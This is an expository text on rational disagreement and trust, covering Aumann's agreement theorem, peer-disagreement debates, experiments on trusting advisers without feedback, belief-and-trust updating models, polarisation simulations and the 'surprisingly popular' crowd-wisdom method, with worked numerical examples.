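In the football study, none of the following readily explained the differences: the analysts' expertise, their initial beliefs, or other analysts' ratings of their work. Before submitting their final estimates, the teams received comments on their methods from several other teams and could revise those methods.

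## Disagreement that persists after opinions are shared

The teams in the football study still disagreed after commenting on one another's methods. A theorem from 1976 implies that, under certain conditions, two people who keep telling each other their opinions will end up agreeing. If they don't, at least one of the conditions has failed, but only some of these failures are a reason to trust them less.

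### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give a claim the same probability under three conditions. They must have a *common prior*, meaning they would have given everything the same probability before either saw any evidence. Each must revise that prior by Bayes' rule. Their opinions must also be *common knowledge*, meaning each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. They don't need to have the same evidence or know what evidence the other has.

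An example of Aumann's shows that common knowledge requires more than knowing each other's opinions. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes in a row, and the claim is that it is in an end box, 1 or 4. Ann knows only whether the ball is in the left pair or the right pair. Bob knows only whether it is in box 4. The ball is in box 1, so Ann gives the claim a probability of 1/2, and Bob, who can rule out only box 4, gives it 1/3.

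Ann and Bob can each work out the other's opinion before either speaks. Ann knows that the ball is not in box 4, so she knows that Bob thinks 1/3. Bob knows that Ann thinks 1/2, because she would think so whichever pair the ball was in. But as far as Bob knows, the ball could be in box 3. If it were, Ann would not know whether his opinion was 1/3 or 1. Their opinions are therefore not common knowledge, so Ann and Bob can disagree.

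The proof of the theorem starts with all the boxes that common knowledge does not rule out. Ann's evidence sorts them into groups, and if her opinion is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group. Her opinion is then the claim's probability across all those boxes. By the same reasoning, Bob's opinion is that probability too, so the two opinions are equal.

### An exchange of opinions

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two people with a common prior can reach this point by taking turns stating their opinions, if each could have observed only finitely many things. Here is the exchange for the ball in box 1.

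| Speaker | Opinion | What it reveals | Boxes a listener thinks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this for either pair | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob | 1/3 | The ball is not in box 4, or he would say 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ann | 1/2 | The ball is in the left pair, or she would now say 0 | 1, 2 |
| Bob | 1/2 | Nothing new | 1, 2 |

Ann's second announcement is the same as her first, but Bob learns more from it. If the ball were in the right pair, Ann would have learned from Bob's answer that it was in box 3. Bob moves all the way to her opinion instead of halfway, because he treats her number as a clue to what she has seen.

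Agreement can take a long time. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that two perfectly rational people with a common prior could produce any finite series of opinions, except a series in which one person is completely certain and the other doesn't agree at once. Apart from that exception, a finite record of disagreement never strictly proves that one of Aumann's conditions has failed. In one of the paper's examples, the opinions run 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4 before both people settle on 3/4.

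Persistent disagreement can still make a failure very likely. In the table, someone who hears only the conversation always agrees with the last speaker. When three boxes remain, for example, the listener also thinks 1/3. The average of the possible next opinions, weighted by their probability, must equal the listener's current opinion, because a listener who expected a higher one should already have moved up. So after an opinion of 1/4, the next opinion can be 3/4 at most a third of the time, and the same limit applies to a drop from 3/4 to 1/4. Four such swings in a row should happen in at most one conversation in 81.

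Scott Aaronson proved a more general limit in 2005, which Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) report in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. Two people can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging an amount of information at most proportional to 1/(δε²). Halving ε, the gap they will tolerate, multiplies this limit by four. The limit does not depend on how much either person knows, so having a lot of evidence to discuss does not by itself justify endless disagreement.

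### Agreeing on the wrong number

Ann and Bob's pooled evidence leaves boxes 1 and 2, so 1/2 is the right answer for them. But people who exchange opinions don't always reach the answer that their pooled evidence supports. In the parity case, two people agree on 0.5 from the start and learn nothing from saying so.

An online review, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, has a less extreme example. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random. Each knows which toss they saw but not which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin's probability rises to 94%, because she may have seen the other toss. She then moves to 94% as well, and neither changes their estimate again.

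The pooled evidence supports 90% if they saw the same toss and 99% if they saw different tosses. Their agreed figure is wrong either way, and they could correct it just by saying which toss each of them saw. Two experts who don't know whether they have read the same report are in much the same position.

*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) proves that if agents' evidence is conditionally independent and they exchange opinions until they agree, their shared opinion is the one that all their evidence together supports. The result does not apply to opinions that happen to match before the exchange. For example, two agents who start at even odds and each reach 80% from separate evidence should both move to 94% after exchanging opinions.

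Frongillo and colleagues give a different condition, that the two agents' evidence must be *substitutes*. Learning one agent's evidence must improve an estimate less for someone who already has the other's, whatever part of the evidence has already been revealed. The parity case badly violates this condition because either coin is useless alone but determines the answer once the other is known.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that cases in which the agreed opinion differs from the pooled answer are rare, but this depends on people stating exact figures. Suppose two people each roll a die in private, then state the probability that their numbers match. With fair dice, both say 1/6 whatever they roll. Now suppose the dice are slightly uneven, so that a six comes up 17.0% of the time and every other number has its own slightly lower chance. Someone who rolls a six will say 17.0%, which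 reveals the roll. But people usually round their figures, and "about 17%" reveals almost nothing.

### Why a disagreement lasts

When two people still disagree after exchanging opinions at length, they may have started with different priors. Suppose Ann gave a claim 20% and Bob gave it 80%, and both then saw the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Ann is now at 50% and Bob at 94%, and both revised correctly. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, but many Bayesians disagree. It is also doubtful that people and machines share a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops that assumption, because an AI system can't be expected to share a prior with every person on every task.

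Different priors matter for reliability, even though they are not a sign of bad reasoning. If Ann gives each of many similar claims a 50% chance of being true and Bob gives each 94%, the share that is true can match at most one of those figures. So at least one of them is a poor guide to such claims, although the disagreement doesn't show which.

Disagreement caused by distrust gives less reason to doubt anyone's reliability. Aumann notes that stating opinions makes them common knowledge only if the people trust each other. If Bob suspects that Ann is bluffing about the ball, he may ignore her second announcement and stay at 1/3 while she stays at 1/2. Both are honest and reason well, so their disagreement shows only that one of them is suspicious. In a larger group, though, suspicion can drive opinions further apart.

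Of the explanations for persistent disagreement, bad reasoning counts most directly against an agent. Aumann mentions the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described two years earlier, and Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. But two faultless reasoners can also keep disagreeing if each suspects that the other has misjudged the evidence.

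People who meet Aumann's conditions would infer what they needed from each other's opinions, so unshared evidence can't explain a lasting disagreement between them. Real people often can't infer that much. In another of Aumann's examples, two people regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One tosses it four times and gets three heads, and the other tosses it four times and gets three tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3. But 2/3 is also the right opinion after a single toss that lands heads, so neither can tell how much evidence the other has, and each may lean towards their own opinion. If they described their tosses to each other, they would count four heads and four tails and agree on 1/2.

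Different evidence is the most harmless explanation and the easiest to check. If the agents agree once they share their evidence, their earlier disagreement is little reason to doubt either of them. If they still disagree, the other explanations become more likely.

### When unlimited data don't help

Enough shared evidence can overcome a difference in priors if people know what the evidence means. For example, ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would take both Ann's 20% and Bob's 80% above 99.99%. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies people who are slightly unsure what the evidence means. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites may conclude that a country has a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere in the country, they should start to suspect their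 instruments.

Suppose that 70% of a test's results are positive if a claim is true and 30% if it is false, but there is a 1% chance that the manufacturer swapped the positive and negative labels. After unlimited testing, 70% of the results are positive. Either the claim is true and the labels are right, or the claim is false and the labels are wrong. The results multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 99, so someone who started out giving it a 50% probability ends at 99%, while someone who started at 1% ends at 50%. Both expect 70% of future results to be positive, so more testing of the same kind will never resolve their disagreement, but checking the labels would.

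In this example, the gap shrinks as a swap becomes less likely. But the main result of Acemoglu and colleagues is that even a vanishingly small uncertainty can leave a large disagreement. Suppose two analysts both start out 50% sure of a claim. One is 99% sure that 70% of results will be positive if the claim is true, and the other is 99% sure that the figure will be 71%. If the claim is false, both give a 0.5% chance to a figure of 70%. If it is true, the analyst who expects 71% gives that figure only a 0.01% chance. Before the test, both are almost certain that they will learn the truth. The figure turns out to be 70%. The analyst who expected 71% ends up 98% sure that the claim is false, while the other ends up more than 99% sure that it is true.

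It is strange to expect 71% and then treat 70% as a sign that the claim is false, and the result depends on how likely people think surprising frequencies are. In one standard version of the model, agreement is fragile if this probability falls slowly with distance from the expected frequency, but not if it falls as quickly as in a bell curve. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that opinions can stay close for a long time before they separate. Disagreement of this kind means that someone is badly wrong, though everyone may have reasoned well.

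### The restaurant bill

Philosophers have concentrated on people who have already shared their evidence. They call two people *epistemic peers* if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging such evidence. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the example of five friends who split a restaurant bill equally after adding a 20% tip. One of them, whom we can call Ann, calculates in her head that each person owes $43. Another, Bob, gets $45. Ann and Bob have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or drunk tonight.

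Christensen thinks that Ann should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely. Even if each person is right 99% of the time, they can't both be right now, so each one's chance of being right falls to just under 50%, as it did for equally trusted witnesses who named different culprits. Even if Ann feels that her own calculation is clearly correct, she could have predicted that feeling before they started and would still have said that they were equally likely to be wrong in any disagreement.

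On a *conciliatory* view, people should move towards a peer who disagrees with them. Adam Elga defends a version called the equal weight view, which counts a peer's opinion as much as one's own. Giving two opinions equal weight doesn't always mean averaging them. If Ann is 92% sure of something and finds that Bob has independently reached 91% from the same evidence, she should become more confident, because his opinion is a check on her reasoning.

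*Steadfast* views allow people to keep their opinions in at least some such cases. *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly, 2006) argues that a peer's disagreement is not in itself a reason for someone who has thoroughly examined the evidence to change their opinion. Others defend steadfastness by arguing that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who have the same data on the same patient. One thinks a diagnosis is 65% likely, the other thinks it is 35% likely, and the treatment for it is extremely painful. It would be wrong for the first doctor to order the treatment while admitting that 35% is just as reasonable.

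Kelly later took a middle position, the total evidence view, on which a peer's opinion is one more piece of evidence to add to the original evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, two peers have the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2. One correctly says 0.2, and the other says 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, regardless of what the evidence supports. Kelly finds this implausible. On the total evidence view, the peer who said 0.2 should move up, but not as far as 0.5. Kelly finds the equal weight view even less plausible when the evidence supports 0.3 but the peers say 0.7 and 0.9, because splitting the difference would leave them both confident in a claim that they have no good reason to believe.

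In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen accepts that it is not rational for the two peers who said 0.7 and 0.9 to settle on 0.8. They have responded properly to each other's opinions, but they are still misjudging the original evidence. A conciliatory view is about how to respond to disagreement, and following it can't correct every earlier mistake.

This dispute matters less than it may seem for someone without an answer key. Kelly agrees that an onlooker who knows only that one peer says 0.2 and the other 0.8 can reasonably settle on 0.5. He also accepts that the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence. The total evidence view gives different advice only to people who can assess the evidence themselves. Under that view, whoever assessed it correctly should change their opinion less. Since the peers disagree about who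 that is, the advice is hard to follow, even if Kelly is right about what it is reasonable to believe. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, the open question is instead whether evidence that one's reasoning may be flawed should change one's opinion about the subject itself. If it should, a conciliatory view probably follows.

### Assessing a peer independently

Conciliatory views depend on a principle that Christensen calls *Independence*: when deciding how much weight to give someone who disagrees, one should not rely on the reasoning behind one's own opinion on the disputed question. Otherwise Ann could reason that the answer is $43, so Bob must have made a mistake and she can ignore him. Anyone could dismiss any number of experts in this way.

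In one apparent counterexample, Bob says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Ann can surely ignore him, and her reason seems to be that his answer is wrong. Christensen instead attributes this to a difference in method. Ann has made a common-sense check, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she has good reason to think that Bob hasn't.

High confidence alone would not justify holding firm when someone disagrees. Suppose Bob has a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, and checking it requires adding three long numbers. Ann adds them, finds no match and is more than 99.9999% sure that he has lost. Bob adds them and announces that he has won. Christensen says that if Bob isn't joking, Ann's confidence should fall a long way. If each of them adds correctly 99% of the time, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any number, the chance that Bob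 lost but got the winning number by mistake is about 1 in 100 million. The chance that Bob won and Ann made a mistake is about the same, so her probability that he has lost should fall to about 50%.

In a harder case, Ann has worked out the bill on paper and with a calculator, and has checked it several times. Bob appears to have done the same, but he still says $45. Most people think Ann can stay confident. Christensen argues that she can do so without relying on her answer, because two careful people would hardly ever disagree about this, so something strange must have happened. Bob may be joking or only pretending to check, and Ann can rule out these explanations for herself but not for him.

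This matters here but not in the original case. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Bob is joking. If Ann and Bob each make a slip in mental arithmetic once in 100 times, a joke is very unlikely to be the explanation, and Ann's chance of being right is barely above 50%. If careful checking reduces slips to one in a million, a joke becomes by far the most likely explanation, and her chance of being right is 99%.

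Independence also seems to give too much power to people who dispute everything. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded. If Ann sets aside the beliefs he rejects, she has almost no way left to show that she is the better judge. Christensen answers that she needs to change her mind only to the extent that she has independent reason to think him as good a judge as she is. Knowing almost nothing about a stranger gives her no such reason. This seems right, but it means the principle gives little guidance about agents with no track record.

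Repeated disagreement can supply some of the missing information. In Christensen's example, 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of facts, and the other 1%, from a careless publisher, are right about only 1%. Ann is certain that hers is one of the accurate ones, but she knows nothing about Bob's. They look up a series of unrelated yes-or-no facts, and their almanacs disagree every time. If the errors are independent, her probabilities change as follows.

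| Disagreements so far | Bob's almanac is a bad one | Ann's is right about the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.7% |

One disagreement greatly reduces Ann's confidence in her almanac's answer, but two more restore it, because two good almanacs would almost never disagree three times in a row. She relied on her certainty about her own almanac to reach this conclusion and used none of the disputed facts, so she has respected Independence. If Bob were equally certain about his almanac, the same three disagreements would convince him that hers was the bad one.

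## Learning whom to trust by checking against one's own view

Ann could tell that Bob's almanac was bad because she was certain hers was good. People are seldom that sure of their own answers, but they often judge others in much the same way. We tend to think people are well informed if they keep telling us what we already believe, and careless if they keep contradicting us. This method requires only our own answers, not an answer key. Whether it works depends on how good those answers are and on whether other people share our mistakes.

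### When agreement with oneself is a good guide

A judge answers yes-or-no questions and compares her answers with those of two advisers. She is right 75% of the time, one adviser is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. By the earlier formula for agreement rates, she agrees with the better adviser on 65% of questions and with the worse one on 55%. Over enough questions, ranking the advisers by how often they agree with her will put them in the right order, even if she never learns the correct answers.

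| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with the 80% adviser | Agreement with the 60% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 75% | 65% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 48% |

A judge who is right half the time cannot learn which advisers are reliable from how often they agree with her, because she agrees with every adviser equally often. If she does worse than chance, she ranks the advisers backwards and cannot detect the mistake from the agreement rates.

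Even a good judge will underrate her advisers if she treats the agreement rate as their accuracy, since she marks them wrong whenever they are right and she isn't. She would rate the 80% adviser at 65%. She can correct for this with the same formula if she knows her own accuracy. But if she thinks she is right 90% of the time when she is actually right 75% of the time, the correction gives the better adviser only 69%. People who overrate themselves will therefore underrate others, although they may still rank them correctly.

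### Counting the cases where one is sure

A judge can do better by giving more weight to the questions on which she is confident. Suppose her overall accuracy is still 75%, but she gets 95% right on the half of the questions she feels sure about and only 55% right on the other half.

| Questions counted | Agreement with the 80% adviser | Agreement with the 60% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Those she is sure about | 77% | 59% |
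| Those she is unsure about | 53% | 51% |
| All | 65% | 55% |

The advisers' rates of agreement with her differ by 18 percentage points on the first kind of question but only 2 on the second, where her own answers are little better than guesses. If each adviser answers a different set of 100 questions, the better one will agree with her more often about 92% of the time. If she counts only the 50 questions in each set that she feels sure about, this rises to about 97%, despite the smaller sample.

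A judge without an answer key can still use every agreement and disagreement to assess an adviser. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people weight each one by their confidence in their own answer. If the judge is 95% sure of an answer, an adviser who contradicts her has, as far as she can tell, a 5% chance of being right. If she is 55% sure, the chance is 45%, and the disagreement should barely count against the adviser.

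Concentrating on the questions a judge feels sure about improves her ranking of other people only if she is more accurate on those questions. On subjects with a popular misconception, she may feel surest about the questions she gets wrong, and concentrating on them then makes her ranking worse.

### Experiments on trust without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people learn about advisers this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the one with more dots and said how sure they were. An adviser, simulated with a photograph and a recorded voice, then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers. Pescetelli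 and Yeung measured trust by asking participants to rate the advisers and by recording how far each adviser's opinion shifted the participants' confidence.

In the first experiment, 46 people met each of four advisers about 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and their errors were independent of the participants'. Someone without feedback should have agreed with the better advisers on about 62% of the questions and with the worse ones on about 54%. This small difference was apparently enough to learn from, since the better advisers had more influence both in the group that got feedback and in the group that didn't. Participants without feedback also rated the better advisers higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment can't show that feedback made no difference, but it suggests that people can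 learn something about advisers without it.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy by making the advisers' answers depend on the participant's. The table shows the expected results of ten meetings with each adviser if the participant is right seven times and wrong three.

| Adviser's accuracy | Overall agreement | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong |
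|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |
| 80% | 60% | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 |
| 60% | 80% | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 |
| 60% | 60% | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |

The second adviser is the most useful because they correct nearly all of the participant's mistakes, while the third repeats most of them. People without feedback rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far they changed their answers, but agreement had a larger one. People who heard the feedback tone gave more weight to accuracy, though they still favoured advisers who agreed with them.

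The third experiment tested the role of confidence with 48 participants and three advisers. Each adviser was right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant on 58% of questions. The first agreed more often when the participant was right and confident, the second when the participant was right but unsure, and the third equally often in both cases. Participants without feedback trusted the first adviser most, and those with feedback trusted that adviser least. The group with feedback ranked the advisers better, since an adviser who is right when the participant is unsure adds more than one who confirms what the participant already knows.

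The confidence theory predicts that people without feedback will trust the second adviser least, but they trusted that adviser slightly more than the third, and the first adviser's lead over the second was not statistically reliable. There is therefore stronger evidence that people reward agreement than there is for exactly how they weight it.

### Updating belief and trust together

In these experiments, each question was new, but in ordinary life people often hear many reports about one claim. Each report can change both their belief in the claim and their trust in the person making it. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You should become very slightly more inclined to think so, and much less inclined to trust that person. The paper cites experiments, including those in *The Bi-directional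 Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), as evidence that people do revise both their belief and their trust.

Philosophers have two main models of this process. Bovens and Hartmann's resembles the model with ten suspects, in that a source is either always right or answers at random. Olsson's model belongs to a simulation framework called Laputa, which Angere introduced, and it allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%. A source can therefore be worse than random, like a thermometer with its labels swapped. In this model, *trust* is the average of the accuracies that the listener considers possible, weighted by their probability. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, give its two rules. When a source asserts a claim,

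new odds of the claim = old odds × trust / (1 − trust)

new weight of accuracy x = old weight × (xP + (1 − x)(1 − P)), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

P is how probable the listener thought the claim was before the report. The bracket in the second rule is the chance that a source with accuracy x would make this report, either because the claim is true and the source is right or because it is false and the source is wrong. If P is 50%, the bracket is the same for every x, so the listener's trust in the source doesn't change. Trust rises if P is above 50% and falls if P is below 50%.

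### How an early mistake can last

Problems arise when the listener's belief is wrong. Suppose Ann has no idea whether the water in a village well is safe. Four neighbours, who have all heard the same false rumour, tell her that it is. Bob then tests the water on four different days and correctly reports each time that it is unsafe. Ann starts with a trust of 67% in everyone, considers each possible level of accuracy likely in proportion to its size, and treats the neighbours as independent. Each neighbour doubles her odds that the water is safe, so she is 94% sure of it before Bob's first report.

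| Bob's reports so far | Ann's belief that the water is safe | Her trust in Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 67% |
| 1 | 89% | 53% |
| 2 | 88% | 44% |
| 3 | 90% | 37% |
| 4 | 94% | 32% |

Bob's first report makes Ann a little less sure that the water is safe and much less sure that Bob is reliable. After the second, she thinks he is wrong more often than right, so every later warning makes her more confident that the water is safe. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source can't be worse than random. If Ann applied that model one report at a time, she would stop listening to Bob and stay about 87% sure that the water is safe.

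If Ann had heard the same eight reports in the opposite order, with Bob first, she would have ended up only 37% sure that the water was safe. Von Sydow and colleagues note that learning in Olsson's model depends on order in this way. Ann's belief about the water and her trust in Bob both come from the same earlier reports, but at each step she treats them as unrelated. If she instead kept a record of all eight reports and worked out her belief and her trust together, she would be 76% sure in either order. Further warnings from Bob would then keep lowering her confidence, reaching 50% after his fifteenth, because a source who always gives the same result is probably either very accurate or very inaccurate, and Ann began by thinking accuracy more likely.

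### What the simulations found

In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) tested whether adjusting trust in a source improves accuracy, using simulated agents who each received ten reports about a claim. Some agents adjusted their trust by Olsson's rules, and others assumed throughout that the source was right 66% of the time. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those who adjusted their trust did slightly worse when the source was a good one. Neither group could recognise a source that was usually wrong, because agents who began by trusting it took its reports as evidence for the wrong answer, which further reports then seemed to confirm.

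Adjusting trust was more useful for agents who started with good information about how often claims of this kind were true, though their errors remained large in many conditions. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, similarly concludes that the strategy needs sufficiently accurate background knowledge. As with the table of judges, checking others against one's own view works only if that view is good to begin with.

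Von Sydow and colleagues then put 50 agents in a network where they could also tell one another what they believed about a claim. The claim was true, and the evidence each agent received from the world was right 66% of the time. At first, the agents who adjusted their trust moved towards the truth faster than those with fixed trust, but the fixed-trust agents later overtook them. In some runs, the agents who adjusted their trust split into groups with opposite beliefs, and each group came to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own belief.

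In their 2024 paper, Hahn and colleagues measured how often such splits occur. They counted a population as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and at least one was as sure that it was false. Isolated agents with fixed trust never polarised. Adjusting trust produced some polarisation without communication, and communication produced some with fixed trust, so distrust is not the only cause. The two together produced more, especially in larger networks. All the agents treated one another's opinions as independent, so they counted the same evidence again each time it came back from someone else. Polarisation arose without any agent preferring one answer to the other, so it is not by itself evidence of wishful thinking.

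### Scientists who stop listening to each other

Sharing data instead of opinions may not prevent this, as O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) show in *Scientific Polarization*. In their model, scientists choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better, though they think it could be slightly worse. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment they currently think is better and shares the results with everyone else. Only the new treatment provides any information, because everyone already knows how well the old one works.

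If the scientists trust all results equally, they always reach a consensus, usually the right one. O'Connor and Weatherall then let them doubt results that come from people with different beliefs. In one of their examples, a scientist who is 60% sure that the new treatment is better tries it on ten patients, and it works for seven. This raises the scientist's confidence to 88%. A colleague who started at 30% would rise to 68% if they fully trusted the result, but they discount it because their beliefs differ from the scientist's, and rise only to 45%. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 30 to 43 percentage points, so the colleague will trust the scientist's next result less.

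With the same degree of distrust, scientists ignore anyone whose belief differs from theirs by 50 points or more. A colleague who started at 20% would rise only to 27% in this example, leaving a gap of 61 points. The colleague uses only the old treatment, so if everyone who tries the new one is that confident, the colleague will ignore all the evidence about it and never change their mind.

Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of the simulations ended in polarisation, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since the percentages depend on which settings are included. The more informative result is that greater distrust led to more polarisation and left more scientists with the wrong belief. Even distrust too weak to cause permanent polarisation made agreement take two or three times as long.

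They compare this with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors treat patients who have lasting symptoms with long courses of antibiotics, while most believe the infection is gone and the symptoms have other causes. Both sides want to help the same patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence. The model shows that distrust could sustain such a dispute without bad faith or incompetence. It doesn't show that this happened here, and it gives no reason to think the two sides have equally good evidence.

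### Trusting a source because of what it taught

A person can also get stuck trusting a single source. In *Interpretive Blindness*, Asher and Hunter (2021) describe a reader who relies on one news outlet and starts out 60% sure that it is trustworthy. The reader considers each new instalment four times as likely if the outlet is trustworthy as if it isn't. The first instalment therefore raises the odds of trustworthiness from 6:4 to 24:4, or 86%, and the probability reaches 96% after the second and 99% after the third. Asher and Hunter point out that this can happen even if later instalments only repeat earlier ones. If the reader also assumes that the outlet covers everything important, any fact it leaves out will seem improbable, and any other source that reports that fact will seem less trustworthy.

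A reader who counts an outlet's repetition of a claim as new evidence makes the same mistake as someone who runs a blood sample through the same machine again to confirm the result. One remedy is to judge the outlet by general standards, such as whether its predictions come true and whether other sources confirm its reports. Asher and Hunter doubt that this is always enough, because a skilled propagandist can answer every criticism and attack the critics. A reader who learned from the propagandist which critics to believe will find those answers convincing. Asher and Hunter call a source *argumentatively complete* if it can respond this way to any objection, and give the example of a climate denier who always finds a way to undercut the scientific case.

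### What breaks the loop

We need to consider what a source says when deciding whether to trust it. A thermometer that reads 60 degrees in a comfortable living room is broken, and we know this only because we already have a good idea of the temperature. Similarly, O'Connor and Weatherall argue that if a paediatrician says cow's milk has no nutrition, a parent has good reason to doubt the paediatrician's other advice. They also mention the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, which spread misleading results about smoking. In a related model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, a community with one such biased member formed better beliefs when the others could learn to discount that member's evidence.

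In the well example, Ann was also right to lower her trust in Bob. If she had worked everything out together from the full record, her trust in him would still have fallen, from 67% to 42%. But she mistakenly treated four repetitions of one rumour as independent evidence, and then let a belief based on them decide how much each of Bob's reports counted.

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most other sources' data, rather than sources whose conclusions differ from one's own. Each side would then no longer judge sources by its own belief, but the method fails if most of the sources have copied from one another, as Ann's neighbours had. For Lyme disease, they propose asking independent researchers to review the evidence, because each side may listen to someone whose views are closer to its own than its opponents' views are.

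Changing whom people listen to can also help. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated two groups with opposite biases. When agents seldom learned the right answers and chose advisers they trusted, both groups kept their biases. When they met advisers at random, the biases soon disappeared. But the two biases lay on either side of the truth, so mixing the groups brought everyone closer to it. If both groups had leaned the same way, meeting at random could not have corrected them.

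Feedback doesn't have this limitation, and in the same simulations it removed the biases even when agents chose their own advisers. The feedback can be about claims other than the disputed one. Suppose Ann had first asked Bob to test ten water samples whose quality she already knew, and he had got nine right. Her trust in him would have started at 85% instead of 67%, and his first two reports about the well would have lowered her belief that the water was safe from 94% to 41%. This assumes that he is as good at testing wells as at testing the samples.

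## Comparing evaluations with predictions of others' evaluations

A judge who trusts advisers for agreeing with her will lose trust in one who knows more than she does. A majority vote has a similar fault, because it overrules a well-informed minority whenever most people share a mistake. One remedy is to also ask people how they expect others to answer. Someone who knows the truth about a popular misconception often knows that it is popular, while people who hold it may not realise that anyone disagrees.

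### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, and those who said no expected to be in the minority. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, which is the one given by more people than respondents predicted.

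Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes even though it isn't. Everyone knows these two figures and starts out thinking Philadelphia is as likely to be the capital as not. Each person then gets some evidence that points towards yes or no.

Someone whose evidence points towards yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and so is 60% sure that Philadelphia is the capital. Someone whose evidence points towards no has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and gives it only a 20% chance. They predict the share of yes answers as follows:

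Prediction of someone who says yes: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

Prediction of someone who says no: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Since 60% of people say yes, the average predicted share of yes answers is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. People therefore predict, on average, that about 27% will say no, but 40% do. This makes no the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

The method works because an answer gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false. People aren't sure whether it is true, so their predictions lie between the two figures, and on average they underestimate the votes for the right answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions with a very large group of ideal reasoners, who must share a common prior, have conditionally independent evidence, and know how common each answer would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

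People can fall somewhat short of this ideal without changing the result. If everyone predicted votes only for the case they thought more likely, the average prediction would be 78%, and "no" would still win. If half the people found the second question too hard and wrote 50%, the average would fall to about 62%, just enough for "no" to win.

### What votes and confidence leave out

A simpler approach might be to ask people how sure they are. The table compares the Philadelphia example with a similar one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina.

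| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that it is the capital | 50% | 33% |
| Yes answers if it is the capital | 90% | 60% |
| Yes answers if it is not | 60% | 20% |
| Actual yes answers | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 80% | 80% |
| Average prediction of yes answers | 73% | 38% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

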